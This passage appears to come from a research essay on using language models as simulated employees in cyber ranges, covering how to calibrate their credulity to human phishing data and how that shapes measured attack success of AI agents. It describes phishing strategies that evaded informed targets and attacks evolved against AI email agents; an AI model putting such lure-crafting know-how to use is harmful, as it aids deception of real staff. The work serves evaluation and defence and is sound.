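According to the paper's own review, people low in conscientiousness tend to be less guarded online and more vulnerable to phishing. In the simulation, however, highly conscientious victims were especially easy to deceive, above all when the attacker posed as a funding agency. The paper explains this by citing other research, in which conscientious people follow rules and directives. That may be true of some people in some situations, but if the less conscientious victims had done worse, the paper could have cited its own review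 as confirmation. The literature is varied enough to support either outcome, so agreement with it is a weak test of the simulation.

PsyPost's *Younger more extroverted and more agreeable individuals are more vulnerable* reports on a study of real people in which conscientious and emotionally stable participants were less vulnerable to phishing emails, while extraverted and agreeable ones were more vulnerable. Both simulations match these findings on agreeableness but contradict them on conscientiousness. Asfour and Murillo's simulated extraverts, who never gave up a password, also contradict them. Research on who falls for phishing has produced inconsistent findings, so one study doesn't settle which traits make people vulnerable, but it should make a designer doubt that a list of traits produces realistic behaviour.

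A simulator model told to play a conscientious employee may act out that trait by diligently completing the attacker's request, whereas a conscientious person might consider it part of the job to check who is asking. If so, designers who give half of the staff high conscientiousness to make the company varied may be making that half gullible.

The SE-VSim paper acknowledges that its simulation is prone to hallucination and sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with the person it is talking to. Sycophancy is a particular problem when a language model plays a victim, because it would make every simulated personality more credulous as a conversation continues. Measuring this effect would require people in the same conversations for comparison.

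### What the target knows about phishing

Most companies give their staff some security training, so designers may want simulated employees to have had it too. Sato and colleagues varied how much their simulated social-media user knew about phishing. One version had no special knowledge. Another had official British advice on spotting scams in its prompt, which lists authority, urgency, emotion, scarcity and current events as warning signs. The best-informed version had a description of 16 psychological techniques that social engineers use.

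Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters both wrote the lures and played the user. In each generation, the user rated three messages from each of 15 attack strategies. The best strategies survived, and the model varied some of them by adding an idea from a list of 250 psychological theories and effects.

The median strategy's rating against the user with no special knowledge rose from about 4.6 out of 10 in the first generation to 7 in the thirtieth. A typical early message announced an amazing deal and warned the user not to miss it. A later one praised the user's reviews of technical gadgets and promised that visiting the page would support a more sustainable retail system.

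The two informed users were harder to persuade, but their ratings also rose gradually. The strategies that survived against the user who had read the official advice avoided the listed warning signs and relied on curiosity and the approval of others. Those that survived against the best-informed user built rapport and made the attacker seem authentic. Sato and colleagues also tested a user that learned from the ten most effective messages after every generation. Its ratings dropped sharply at first, then rose and fell again as the attacker adapted.

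These results suggest that the content of a simulated employee's security training affects which attacks work, as well as how many. A clerk whose persona lists five warning signs may be very alert to those five and little else, much like the models that followed Litvak's domain rule. The clerk would also remember all five every time. Sato and colleagues note that people have limited attention and memory and can't apply extensive security knowledge consistently. A persona that includes the training material word for word could therefore be more cautious than a person who took the same course.

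Sato and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain whether the later lures would deceive more people than the early ones. They validated neither the ratings nor the lures with human participants. The link in every message led to a product page on Amazon's own domain, so a high rating may partly reflect that the link looked harmless. Llama 3.1 played both attacker and target, so the strategies that survived were those that Llama 3.1 rated highly. The claim about sustainable retail, for example, might have put a person off.

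### Simulated and real customers

None of these studies compared its simulated victims with people who received the same messages. The most direct comparisons between simulated and real people come from customer service, where researchers have used a test called τ-bench. In this test, an AI service agent helps a customer with an airline booking or an online order, and an automatic check afterwards compares the company's records with the correct result. A language model normally plays the customer, following instructions that say what the customer wants.

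*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaced that model with 451 people, who followed the same instructions on the same 165 tasks. Another 31 language models also played the customer. The agent, always GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models, reaching up to 77.8%. The researchers call this an "easy mode", because the simulated customers supplied complete information and stayed cooperative when the agent made mistakes.

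More capable models did not reliably simulate people better. Zhou and colleagues scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely its behaviour, outcomes and ratings matched those of people. The best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. Scores rose with general capability among OpenAI's GPT models but not reliably in other families. Four models trained specifically to simulate people or characters scored lower than most general models, and the agent succeeded less often with them than with real people. The researchers attribute this to the four models' trouble following the instructions, so the lower success rates were not a sign of realism.

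In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first changed only the model that played the customer. The agent was GPT-4o throughout, but its success rate on 115 retail tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The newer model may have seen the benchmark during training, which could explain some of the difference.

The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels. The levels were based on how often the agent had completed a task in five runs with a simulated customer, from never to always. The simulation underestimated the agent's success with American participants on the hardest tasks, which it had never completed in simulated runs but completed with 30.8% of these participants. It overestimated success on moderate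 tasks, which the agent had completed in 60% of simulated runs but with only 39.0% of American participants.

Part of the error on the hard tasks comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. A task that fails five times in a row isn't necessarily impossible, so another five runs with the same simulated customer would probably have included a few successes. The sorting can't easily explain the 21-point drop on the moderate tasks, although there were only three of them. Over all 18 tasks, the errors largely cancelled out, with an average success rate of 50% in simulation (by design) and 45.2% with American participants. A simulated workforce could similarly have a realistic overall click rate while being too suspicious of some lures and too trusting of others.

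The simulation also matched some people better than others. Seshadri and colleagues found that the gap between simulated and human success, averaged over the six levels, was 11.7 points for white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 20.3 points for Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks with the first group and 39.4% with the second.

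### From customers to employees

Some of the differences between simulated and real customers will probably reappear when a language model plays an employee, because they concern how the model talks. Real customers, for example, gave details bit by bit, while simulated ones tended to supply names, email addresses and order numbers at the start. A simulated technician with the same habit might tell a caller which details the company uses to confirm identity before the caller has to guess.

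Simulated customers also tried to get around obstacles. In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of its turns, for instance by offering an email address when something else had failed. People did so in 8.4% of theirs and complained more readily. At a help desk, a human technician in Martin's position who couldn't reach Helen Marsh on her listed number might tell the caller to try again later. A simulated technician might instead suggest another way to prove her identity, giving an attacking agent an unearned second chance.

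Simulated customers were also more polite than real ones. Seshadri and colleagues found words such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% of real customers' turns. Politeness doesn't necessarily make an employee credulous, but an impatient technician may hang up before a long story can persuade them. A range in which nobody is ever rude or busy probably favours attackers who need several exchanges.

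Zhou and colleagues also asked people and models to rate the conversations afterwards. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human-like than people did, by 55% of the length of the scale. An attacking agent that poses as a colleague also has to pass for a person, so it will seem more convincing than it is if the simulated employee is slow to notice stilted or machine-written language. The finding also casts doubt on simulations that ask the victim to rate a lure, as Sato and colleagues did, because a model's ratings may be higher than a person's.

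People make some mistakes more often than simulated customers do. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers, and found that the customer alone was responsible for 62.2% of the failures in the first group and 40.0% in the second. People misunderstood things or did only part of what they had to do. Some attacks on real staff presumably fail because of similar mistakes, as when a clerk means to help but mistypes the address of the fake login page. Others may succeed because the clerk misread the sender's name. A simulated employee who reads everything and follows instructions exactly would make neither mistake.

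The sensitivity to the choice of model should also carry over, and it could be greater because a single decision by the employee can make an attack by deception fail. A customer service agent, by comparison, does much of its work in company records that the customer can't influence. Litvak's results also suggest that the choice of model matters, since the models' average rates of blocking phishing emails ranged from 32.8% to 96.9% under the same six prompts.

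The "easy mode" finding does not carry over directly to simulated employees. A customer wants the agent to succeed and has no reason to withhold an order number, whereas an employee has to help some people and refuse others. The customer-service studies include nobody whom the customer should refuse, and little that would trigger the suspicion that models acquire from safety training and from reading about phishing. Real employees might therefore be harder or easier to deceive than simulated ones, and a tester cannot correct an attacking agent's score by subtracting the extra success, up to 14 percentage points, that agents had with simulated customers.

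The participants in both studies were also playing a role, with no money or booking of their own at stake. This is a limited problem for studying customer service, where people mostly have to explain what they want, but it would be a larger one for studying deception, because an employee's caution depends on having something to lose.

A simulated technician could therefore be more forthcoming than a real one at the start of a call and more suspicious later. Martin might discuss the ticket system, explain the reset procedure and suggest a good time to ring back, then refuse to help as soon as the caller mentions a password. He would be an unrealistically easy target for an agent that only needed information about the company, and an unrealistically hard one for an agent that needed his login.

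## Matching simulated employees to human data

A tester can check whether Martin Doyle, the simulated help-desk technician, is too trusting or too suspicious by sending him reference messages, which are messages with a recorded success rate on real people. If 10% of real staff clicked on an email and Martin clicks on it in 60% of runs, he is too trusting of that email, and the tester can correct him. But published success rates range from under 2% to over 50%, so the tester first has to decide which people Martin should resemble.

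### How often people fall for phishing emails

Heiding and colleagues report some of the highest click rates, 54% to 56% for expert-written and AI-written emails, compared with 12% for a control email. The 101 participants were students and other university affiliates who had signed up, for a $5 gift card or donation, to receive what the researchers called targeted marketing emails, so an unexpected message was less odd than it would be at work.

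The emails also suited their recipients. The expert email appeared to come from a respected researcher and offered a few places on a project. For the AI emails, the system searched the web for each person's work and collaborators, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the results to write a message. Even the control email, which the researchers adapted from spam in their own inboxes, mentioned a seminar. With about 25 people in each group, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, roughly 4% to 30% for the control email and 35% to 71% for the expert one.

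Employees who received standard templates at work clicked much less often. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) report on an American financial technology firm that sent one simulated phishing email to each of 12,511 employees, of whom 10.4% clicked. Security staff had graded the 19 templates with the Phish Scale, a method from the US standards agency NIST based on an email's visible flaws and how well its story fits the recipient's work. The click rate was 7.0% for easy lures, 8.7% for medium ones and 15.0% for hard ones. Training beforehand made no significant difference.

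*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) found a wider range of click rates among 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system that sent its staff a simulated phishing email in each of eight months. 1.82% of recipients clicked on an email about their Outlook password, while 30.80% clicked on one about vacation policy. An email about enrolling for staff benefits had a similar theme to the vacation one, but only 7.62% clicked on it.

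Yearly figures look worse than per-message figures because each person has many chances to click. Pistachio, which sells phishing tests, sent 2.47 million simulated attacks over 12 months. Its report, *A Year of Phishing Behaviour in SMB and Mid-Market Organisations*, covers 123,692 users at the 648 organisations with a full year of records. Depending on the department, 26% to 41% of users clicked at least once during the year. These are shares of users, not of messages, according to Help Net Security's *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way* (2026). On their first test, 1.57% of users gave away credentials.

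In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), 32.1% of 14,733 employees clicked at least once in 15 months, during which each received eight phishing emails. A tester who used that figure as the chance of clicking on each email would make simulated employees far too gullible, because each would have a 95% chance of clicking on at least one of the eight. To match the study's total, identical employees would need only about a 5% chance of clicking on each email.

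The rates in *Engineered Persuasion* are high for a different reason. This September 2026 study measured intentions, not clicks, and its 180 American participants, all workers, knew that the emails were simulated phishing. They chose to open the link in 31.9% of cases when the email mentioned only their workplace, and in 43.0% when GPT-4o could also use their name, job, duties, a coworker and a shared project. The increase with added detail is more useful to a tester than the rates, which the paper does not treat as estimates of real clicking.

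### A baseline for telephone calls

The closest thing to a telephone baseline comes from Figueiredo and colleagues, who tested an AI caller, ViKing, on 240 online volunteers playing a secretary. Each participant had a sheet of public and sensitive facts about the invented company and took three calls, one of them malicious. The malicious call was an attempt to get the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's login or the secretary's social security number, and 52% of participants disclosed the targeted information. The disclosure rate was highest for the chief executive's number, at 61%, and lowest for the login, at 44%.

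Disclosure depended heavily on instructions. The researchers told the first group of 60 only to be professional, and 77% disclosed. The second group also heard that secretaries shouldn't give confidential information to unknown callers, and the third received examples of such information. The last group watched a video explaining that the company had already suffered telephone attacks and that its employees were responsible for protecting its information, but 33% still disclosed.

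Figures from workplaces are far lower. Verizon's 2026 report, as quoted in Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), gives a median click rate of 2% in phone-based tests and 1.4% in email tests. However, the phone-based tests include text messages, and Verizon struggled to find companies that run such tests. Clicking a link also differs from reading out a password. Neither ViKing nor Verizon's data shows how often a help-desk technician at work gives in to a caller, so any calibration of Martin's behaviour on the phone is provisional.

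| Source | Whom the rates describe | What counts | What a tester can use them for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | University volunteers expecting marketing emails | A click on one email | Tailored emails, if no workplace data exist |
| Rozema and Davis | Staff of one financial firm | A click on, or report of, one email | Standard emails at work, and reporting |
| Ho and colleagues | Staff of one hospital system | A click on each of several emails | The order of lures and the spread between employees |
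| Pistachio | Staff of small and mid-sized organisations | Any click in a year, or credentials on a first test | Totals over a long simulation |
| *Engineered Persuasion* | Workers who knew the emails were fake | A stated intention | The effect of adding workplace detail |
| Figueiredo and colleagues | Volunteers playing a secretary | A secret disclosed on the telephone | The effect of security instructions |

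### Choosing and running the reference messages

A tester needs the wording of each phishing message as well as its click rate, but the wording is often confidential. For example, the hospital's contract with its phishing-test supplier prevented Ho and colleagues from publishing their messages. Testers will probably need a partner company that runs its own phishing tests and is willing to share both the messages and the click rates.

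The messages should range from ones that almost nobody fell for to ones that fooled many people. The hospital's ten lures are a good model because their click rates run from about 2% to 31% and each went to more than 4,900 people. Unpublished messages are preferable because a model could recognise a lure from its training data, which Heiding and colleagues warn may include some phishing emails from public databases. Rewording a published lure reduces that risk, but the recorded click rate may no longer apply.

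Before running anything, the tester should set aside perhaps a third of the messages for the final test, keeping each family of similar messages together. If two password-reset emails differ only in the logo, fitting the simulated staff to one and testing them on the other gives very little evidence that they would match human responses to new messages.

The tester then delivers the remaining messages to the simulated employees' ordinary mailboxes, among legitimate mail, and resets the employees before each trial. About 200 trials per message are enough to measure a 10% click rate to within roughly four percentage points. The tester must count the same action as the human study did and use the same denominator. Workplace click rates normally include recipients who never opened the email, whereas a simulated employee may read everything that arrives, so it could judge each email exactly as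 people do and still click too often.

### Rewording the persona or adjusting the decision

If Martin's rates are wrong, the tester can reword his persona and run the messages again. Martin still makes his own decisions this way, and what he says is likely to match what he does. But wording is a crude control. Litvak moved one model's rate of following phishing links from under 1% to 97% by changing it. A sentence that corrects Martin's response to one email can make his response to another worse, so the tester has to rerun the whole set after each change.

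The tester could check the wording by giving Martin the same four levels of instruction as the human secretaries in ViKing and putting him through similar calls. If his disclosure rate falls from 80% to zero at the first mention of confidentiality, he is reacting to the instructions far more strongly than people did, so even if he matches their rate at one level, he won't match it at the next.

In the other method, software makes the final decision instead of the simulator model. The model reads the message and scores how likely Martin is to comply. The software uses the human data to convert that score into a probability, then draws a random number to decide what he does. The model carries out the decision, for example by opening the link or writing a refusal. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* is a precedent for dividing the work this way. It used a statistical process fitted to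 past email to decide when simulated staff acted, and the model wrote what they sent.

A random draw can reproduce a chosen click rate closely, and the tester can change the rate without touching the persona. However, the reasoning of Martin, the simulated employee, may not match his actions. He might work out that an email is fraudulent and then have to click on it because of the draw. To avoid this, the tester should have the model score the message before it reasons aloud, and then write Martin's thoughts after the draw to fit the outcome.

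If the software makes a new random draw after every message in a conversation, an attacking agent can succeed just by repeating itself. One solution is to draw a single number for Martin at the start of each run and keep it. If the number is 0.3, Martin complies only when a message has more than a 30% chance of success, so sending the same weak story five times doesn't help, but a better story might work. This is stricter than real life, where repetition sometimes wears people down, so the tester could let the number drift slowly if human data supported it.

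For single emails, the random draw is the better method because the human data consist of decisions about single emails. For long calls, there is too little human data to fit the draw, so using careful wording and letting Martin make his own decisions is probably the less bad option.

### A worked example

Suppose Martin's unadjusted persona clicks on one reference email in 2% of trials and on another in 90% (both rates are invented). People click on the same two emails 12% and 54% of the time, the rates for the control and expert emails in Heiding and colleagues' experiment. Martin clicks too rarely on the weak lure and too often on the strong one, so making him more cautious about all emails would correct the second error but worsen the first.

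The adjustment works on the log-odds scale. If a click has probability p, its odds are p / (1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, lower probabilities have negative log-odds and higher ones have positive log-odds. The tester fits a straight line:

log-odds of human rate = a + b × log-odds of persona rate

The persona's rates of 2% and 90% become −3.89 and 2.20. The human rates of 12% and 54% become −1.99 and 0.16. The slope b and the intercept a are therefore

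b = (0.16 + 1.99) / (2.20 + 3.89) ≈ 0.35

a = 0.16 − 0.353 × 2.20 ≈ −0.62

If the persona clicks on a new email in 50% of trials, its log-odds are 0, so the line gives −0.62. Converting that back to a probability gives 1 / (1 + e^0.62), or about 0.35, which the software would then use as Martin's probability of clicking on that email.

The slope is below 1 because the persona exaggerates the difference between lures. Its odds of clicking are 441 times as high for the strong email as for the weak one, while people's odds are less than nine times as high. A straight line through the percentages would also turn a persona rate of 50% into a human rate of about 35%, but it could never give a human rate below 11% or above 59%, whatever the lure. The log-odds line can go lower, turning a persona rate of 0.1% into a human rate of about 4.5%.

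Log-odds are undefined for rates of exactly 0% and 100%. If Martin never clicks in 200 trials, the tester can add half a click and half a refusal to the counts, a common statistical correction. But if he never clicks on any of the weaker lures, the correction can't show which of them are more convincing, so the tester needs a finer score from the model.

Two points determine a line, so this one fits both reference emails exactly whether or not it describes people well. The other rates in the same experiment, 54% and 56%, hardly help because they are so close to the second point. The tester needs messages with click rates between those of the two reference emails. If people click on a third email 20% of the time and the persona clicks on it in 50% of trials, the line's prediction of 35% is badly wrong. Refitting the line to include this email may be sensible, but the tester then needs new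 messages to test it.

Even if the line is correct, the adjusted rate is uncertain because the human rates are. With 25 people per human rate, the 95% interval for the new email runs from about 22% to 51%. The choice of population matters just as much. If the lures with persona rates of 2% and 90% had the financial firm's human rates of 7% and 15%, the new email's adjusted rate would be about 11% instead of 35%.

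### Matching more than the average

The adjustment can't correct a simulated employee that wrongly ranks how convincing emails are, because the ranking stays the same as long as the slope is positive. The hospital's two emails about benefits are a good test of ranking, because the vacation email caught four times as many people as the enrolment email. A model that responds mainly to topic would treat them alike.

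Simulated employees can also be tested on how they react to workplace detail. Participants in *Engineered Persuasion* often called a message convincing when it matched their daily work, but wrong details made them suspicious. One participant noticed an email about lesson plans because their job involved none. A simulated employee can react the same way only if its persona describes the job in enough detail to expose the mistake.

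**Variation between employees.** A range in which all staff have the same chance of clicking can match the average click rate and still be unrealistic. At the hospital, 56% of employees clicked at least once and 3.5% clicked at least four times. The click rates of the eight most widely sent lures imply that, if all employees had been equally susceptible to each lure, about 66% would have clicked at least once and fewer than 1% at least four times. Some employees were evidently much more susceptible than others, and an attacker who writes to enough staff will probably reach one of them.

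The tester can reproduce this by giving each employee a permanent amount to add to their log-odds. Starting from a click rate of 10%, adding 1 gives 23% and subtracting 1 gives 4%. If half of the staff get each value, the average rises to nearly 14%, so the tester has to lower the intercept to bring it back to 10%. Assigning these amounts at random is safer than deriving them from a persona's age. *Phishing in Organizations* found that the youngest employees clicked most, but Figueiredo and colleagues, who studied telephone attacks, found no significant effect of age.

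Testers need to calibrate reporting separately from clicking because people who don't click often don't report the email either. At the financial firm, 9.6% of employees reported the email. Help Net Security's *The best-funded companies open the most phishing attachments* (2026) gives a similar figure, about one in ten, for 13.9 million simulated messages in a benchmark by the security company Fortra. Bank employees reported 31% of the messages. Defence employees reported nearly a quarter but also clicked on 13%, so a tester can't infer one rate from the other.

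The timing of reports also has to match. Rozema and Davis found that the median report arrived after 21 minutes and that 90% arrived within 18.8 hours. Of the 17 templates that drew both clicks and reports, about half drew a report before the first click. Simulated staff who report within seconds would warn the security team earlier than real staff usually do.

**Refusals.** The large workplace studies sent only simulated attacks, so they can't show how often staff refuse legitimate requests. A tester can measure Martin's rate by giving him the legitimate requests described earlier as a control, but needs a human rate to compare it with. A partner company could provide one by counting how often its staff report genuine mail, or how often its help desk turns away a caller who later proves to be an employee. *AgentPhishing* (2026), a benchmark for AI email agents, includes benign emails and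 scores detection separately from compliance. It counts archiving or ignoring a phishing email as detection. That would be misleading for simulated staff, since a busy clerk may archive an email without noticing anything wrong.

How an employee refuses also affects what the attacker can do next. Of the 116 people who did not give ViKing the secret, 48 put the caller off, for instance by offering to transfer the call or asking for an email. An offer to transfer the call gives the attacker another person to deceive, while an outright refusal ends the attempt. If Martin always refuses outright, the tester may have matched the human disclosure rate but removed a route that real staff leave open.

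### New kinds of lure

Calibration assumes that Martin's errors on old lures resemble his errors on new ones. This assumption is weakest for the messages the attacking agent writes during the test, which matter most. Rozema and Davis question whether the Phish Scale will remain useful, because AI-written lures can lack the poor grammar and other flaws it counts. The simulator model may have learned to treat the same flaws as signs of phishing. If so, calibrating on clumsy emails could make Martin look suitably cautious but leave him far too trusting of polished ones.

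AI-written lures also vary too much for a tester to add them to the reference set as a single new kind. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 56 studies and sorted the ways of producing such lures into nine groups, from asking a model directly to retraining it on phishing emails. They call for tests of defences across different models and methods. An agent that can try many messages might also find a phrase that works on the simulator model but not on people. *AgentPhishing* looks for related weaknesses by evolving attack instructions against one model and then trying them on others. A tester should be suspicious of a lure that works only on the model it evolved against, though a lure that works on several models might still not work on people.

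John Wilson of Fortra told Help Net Security that phishing technology keeps changing but that the underlying techniques, such as urgency, authority, fear and greed, do not. A tester could therefore choose reference messages that cover these techniques and expect the calibration to outlast any particular template. Heiding and colleagues' results fit this view, since their automated emails did as well as the experts' emails, though the groups were so small that the study could have missed a difference of 25 points. But covering every technique doesn't guarantee that simulated employees will respond to a new message at the right rate, because responses can vary a lot within one theme, as they did for the hospital's two benefits emails.

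The best reply is to measure how well the calibration transfers. The tester can fit Martin to lures that people wrote, then predict the click rates of AI-written lures that people have also received. Heiding and colleagues' emails would do for a small trial. *Engineered Persuasion* mentions a much larger experiment, in which Czybik and colleagues sent AI-written spear phishing to about 7,700 recipients. If the predictions are off by 15 percentage points, the tester should report an error of at least 15 points with any click rate for a new agent.

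After the test, the tester can also take a few lures that worked on Martin, remove anything harmful and send them to consenting people in similar jobs. With 100 people per lure, a click rate near 35% would be accurate to within about nine points. That is accurate enough to reveal when a lure that fooled Martin in 80% of runs fools hardly any real people. The tester can then add the lure to the reference set for the next agent.

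## How credulity changes measured attack success

Even after calibration, a tester may not know exactly how likely Martin Doyle, the simulated help-desk technician, is to click on a new email. In the worked example, the probability could have been anywhere from 22% to 51%. Moving from one end of that range to the other might hardly change the attacking agent's end-to-end success rate, or might change it fivefold, depending on the scenario.

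### A single target

As in the earlier formula, end-to-end success is the chance of a foothold multiplied by f, the chance of finishing from there. If the agent has to get in through one employee, the chance of a foothold is c, that employee's credulity towards the agent's message:

end-to-end success = c × f

Suppose f, the agent's chance of finishing once it is inside the network, is 30%. The agent then succeeds in 0.3% of runs if credulity is 1% and in 29% if credulity is 97%. Those credulity values are roughly the lowest and highest rates at which GPT-4o-mini followed phishing links when Litvak changed only the system prompt, so rewriting one prompt could multiply the success rate by nearly a hundred. Making the agent more skilled inside the network would multiply the success rate by only 3.3, even if it always finished.

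The newest models complete some ranges in nearly every run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated research company that the AI Security Institute (AISI) built with strong defences and no planted route for an attacker. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra all 11 that were not cut short, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol completed none. The range had no users to deceive and no security team.

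When f is close to 100%, end-to-end success is close to c. If a tester added a clerk to Zero Energy and made the clerk's login the only way in, the test would mostly measure the clerk's credulity. In the actual test, the models started with network access but no login, and a misconfigured router let them reach internal services sooner than AISI intended. AISI plans to test starting positions outside and inside the network in the next version, which would let it measure the two factors separately.

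### Many targets

An agent that can write to everybody may need only one person to comply. If each of 50 employees has a credulity of 2%, each resists with a probability of 98%. If they decide independently, all 50 resist with a probability of 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one complies is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

With f at 30%, end-to-end success is 19%. But if all 50 employees share one model's judgement completely, they all comply or all resist, so the chance that somebody complies stays at 2% and end-to-end success is 0.6%.

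Shared failure is the tendency of employees to fall for, or resist, the same messages. It can be partial. Suppose one lure in ten works on 20% of employees and the other nine work on nobody. Average credulity is still 2%, but somebody complies only if the agent writes that one lure.

| How the employees' decisions are related | Average credulity | Chance that at least one complies | End-to-end success |
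|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2% | 64% | 19% |
| One lure in ten works on 20% of employees | 2% | 10% | 3% |
| One lure in fifty works on everybody | 2% | 2% | 0.6% |

An average of one employee per run complies in all three rows, so a tester who checked only the average click rate would see no difference between the rows. In the middle row, the agent has about the same chance of success with 50 employees as it would with five independent ones.

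In the table, the agent gets one attempt at the rest of the attack, however many logins it collects. If every login gave it a separate 30% chance, success against independent employees would be 26% (1 − 0.994⁵⁰). The true figure is probably closer to 19%, because a well-configured server that stops the agent with one clerk's login will often stop it with another's.

### Estimating and reducing shared failure

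Nobody appears to have measured how often simulated employees in a cyber range fail together, but language models make similar mistakes on other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. This was more common among models from the same company and among more accurate models, even those from different companies.

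In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77, while the paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range among human forecasters. Because people also share some failures, a cyber range should aim for a human level of correlation among its language-model employees, not zero.

To estimate the level, a tester can send the same set of lures to every employee, resetting the employees each time, and record who complied with what. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes a suitable measure. Two models answer each question several times, and the researchers pair every answer from one with every answer from the other. Of the pairs with at least one wrong answer, they calculate the share in which both models gave the same wrong answer.

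For simulated employees, the wrong answer is complying with a lure. If two employees each comply 2% of the time and decide independently, both comply in about 1% of the cases where at least one does. This figure rises to 11% with the partly shared judgement in the table, and to 100% with fully shared judgement. A partner company's phishing tests could provide the same figure for human employees, because they record which employees clicked on the same email.

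The number of lures matters more than the number of employees. If one lure in ten works, a set of 20 has a 12% chance of containing no working lures, and the tester would then conclude that nobody in the company can be fooled. A hundred lures would be a safer minimum. The tester should also run the same personas on a second model. If failures change with the model but hardly with the persona, writing more personas won't help much.

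Using several simulator models reduces shared failure but doesn't remove it. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If every firm used the same model, 75% would get none. With up to 20 different models, about 20% got none, which is what five or six firms choosing independently would produce. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so some of this agreement may not have been error.

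Small disagreements between models can matter a lot when the attacker needs to fool only one employee. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Similarly, a lure that nearly all simulated employees reject may still work on the few who run on another model.

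The tester has to calibrate each model separately before mixing them, because one badly calibrated employee can largely determine whether an attack succeeds. If 49 employees comply 2% of the time and the fiftieth runs on a model that complies 60% of the time, the chance that somebody complies is at least 60%, whatever the other 49 do.

Personas should differ in ways that could change a decision, such as workload, knowledge of the supplier and experience of earlier scams. If software makes the final decision from calibrated probabilities, the tester can also control how correlated the employees' decisions are by giving employees separate or partly linked random numbers.

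### When credulity matters

The effect of credulity depends on how many people the agent can approach and how many of them have to comply. The next table assumes that each person decides independently and that f is 30%.

| Whom the agent must deceive | Credulity 2% | Credulity 10% | Credulity 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular employee | 0.6% | 3% | 6% |
| Any one of 50 employees | 19% | 29.8% | 30% |
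| Two particular employees | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

When an attack needs only one of 50 employees to comply, raising each employee's chance of complying from 10% to 20% hardly changes the success rate, because somebody almost always complies. The result then depends on what the agent does after gaining a foothold. A rough calibration of credulity is enough in this case, provided that the employees decide independently.

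When the agent needs to fool one key person, such as the only technician who can reset passwords, doubling credulity doubles the measured success rate. When it also needs a second person's approval, doubling credulity quadruples the rate, so if credulity could be anywhere from 22% to 51%, the highest possible success rate is about five times the lowest. If the payroll system releases a file only after both Helen Marsh and her manager agree, the tester needs good human data on both of them.

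If all the employees always make the same judgement, every row of the table becomes the same as the top one. At a credulity of 10%, the chance of success then falls from 29.8% to 3% when fooling any one of 50 employees is enough, but rises from 0.3% to 3% when two must agree. A company whose staff all run on one model may therefore look too safe against mass phishing and too easy to breach where an attack needs a second approval.

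Credulity also matters less if the agent has another way in. If it could get a foothold through a software flaw in 60% of runs, independently of what Martin does, raising his credulity from 1% to 97% would raise end-to-end success only from 18% to 30%. Without a breakdown by route, nobody outside Irregular can tell how much scores on CyScenarioBench depend on the employees.

### Comparing two agents

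Very credulous and very suspicious employees both make it hard to tell which of two agents deceives better. Suppose the log-odds of success are 1 higher for agent B's lures than for agent A's at every level of credulity. The table shows, for different levels of Martin's credulity, how often each agent would get his login and how many runs per agent a tester would need for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

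| Agent A gets the login | Agent B gets the login | Runs needed per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | About 1,000 |
| 10% | 23% | About 120 |
| 50% | 73% | About 65 |
| 90% | 96% | About 270 |
| 97% | 98.9% | About 900 |

B is better to the same degree in every row, but a tester with 100 runs per agent would probably miss the difference in the top and bottom rows.

In *AgentPhishing*, the targets were too suspicious for one set of attacks. All six AI email agents resisted every phishing email from public collections, so any two attackers who sent such emails would both have scored zero. When the researchers adapted the emails to each agent, four of the six became much more susceptible and two stayed fairly resistant. Tests with the public emails had missed these large differences between the agents, and a cyber range that used these agents as targets would have given similar scores to all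 but the best attackers.

Success rates can also fail to separate agents at the high end of the scale. After testing Claude Mythos Preview, the AI Security Institute warned that ranges without defences would soon fail to distinguish the most capable models. Both Astra models had perfect scores on Zero Energy, but according to Help Net Security, the median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. If simulated staff comply with almost everything, a tester can similarly compare agents by how many messages each one needed.

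A tester can also choose a difficulty that keeps success rates well away from 0% and 100%. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its shorter hacking tasks. The limit understates what the models can do, but without it their success rates would be too high to calculate how long a task they can handle. A tester can set Martin's credulity for the same reason, as long as nobody presents the resulting success rate as a forecast.

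### A new simulator model can look like a better attacker

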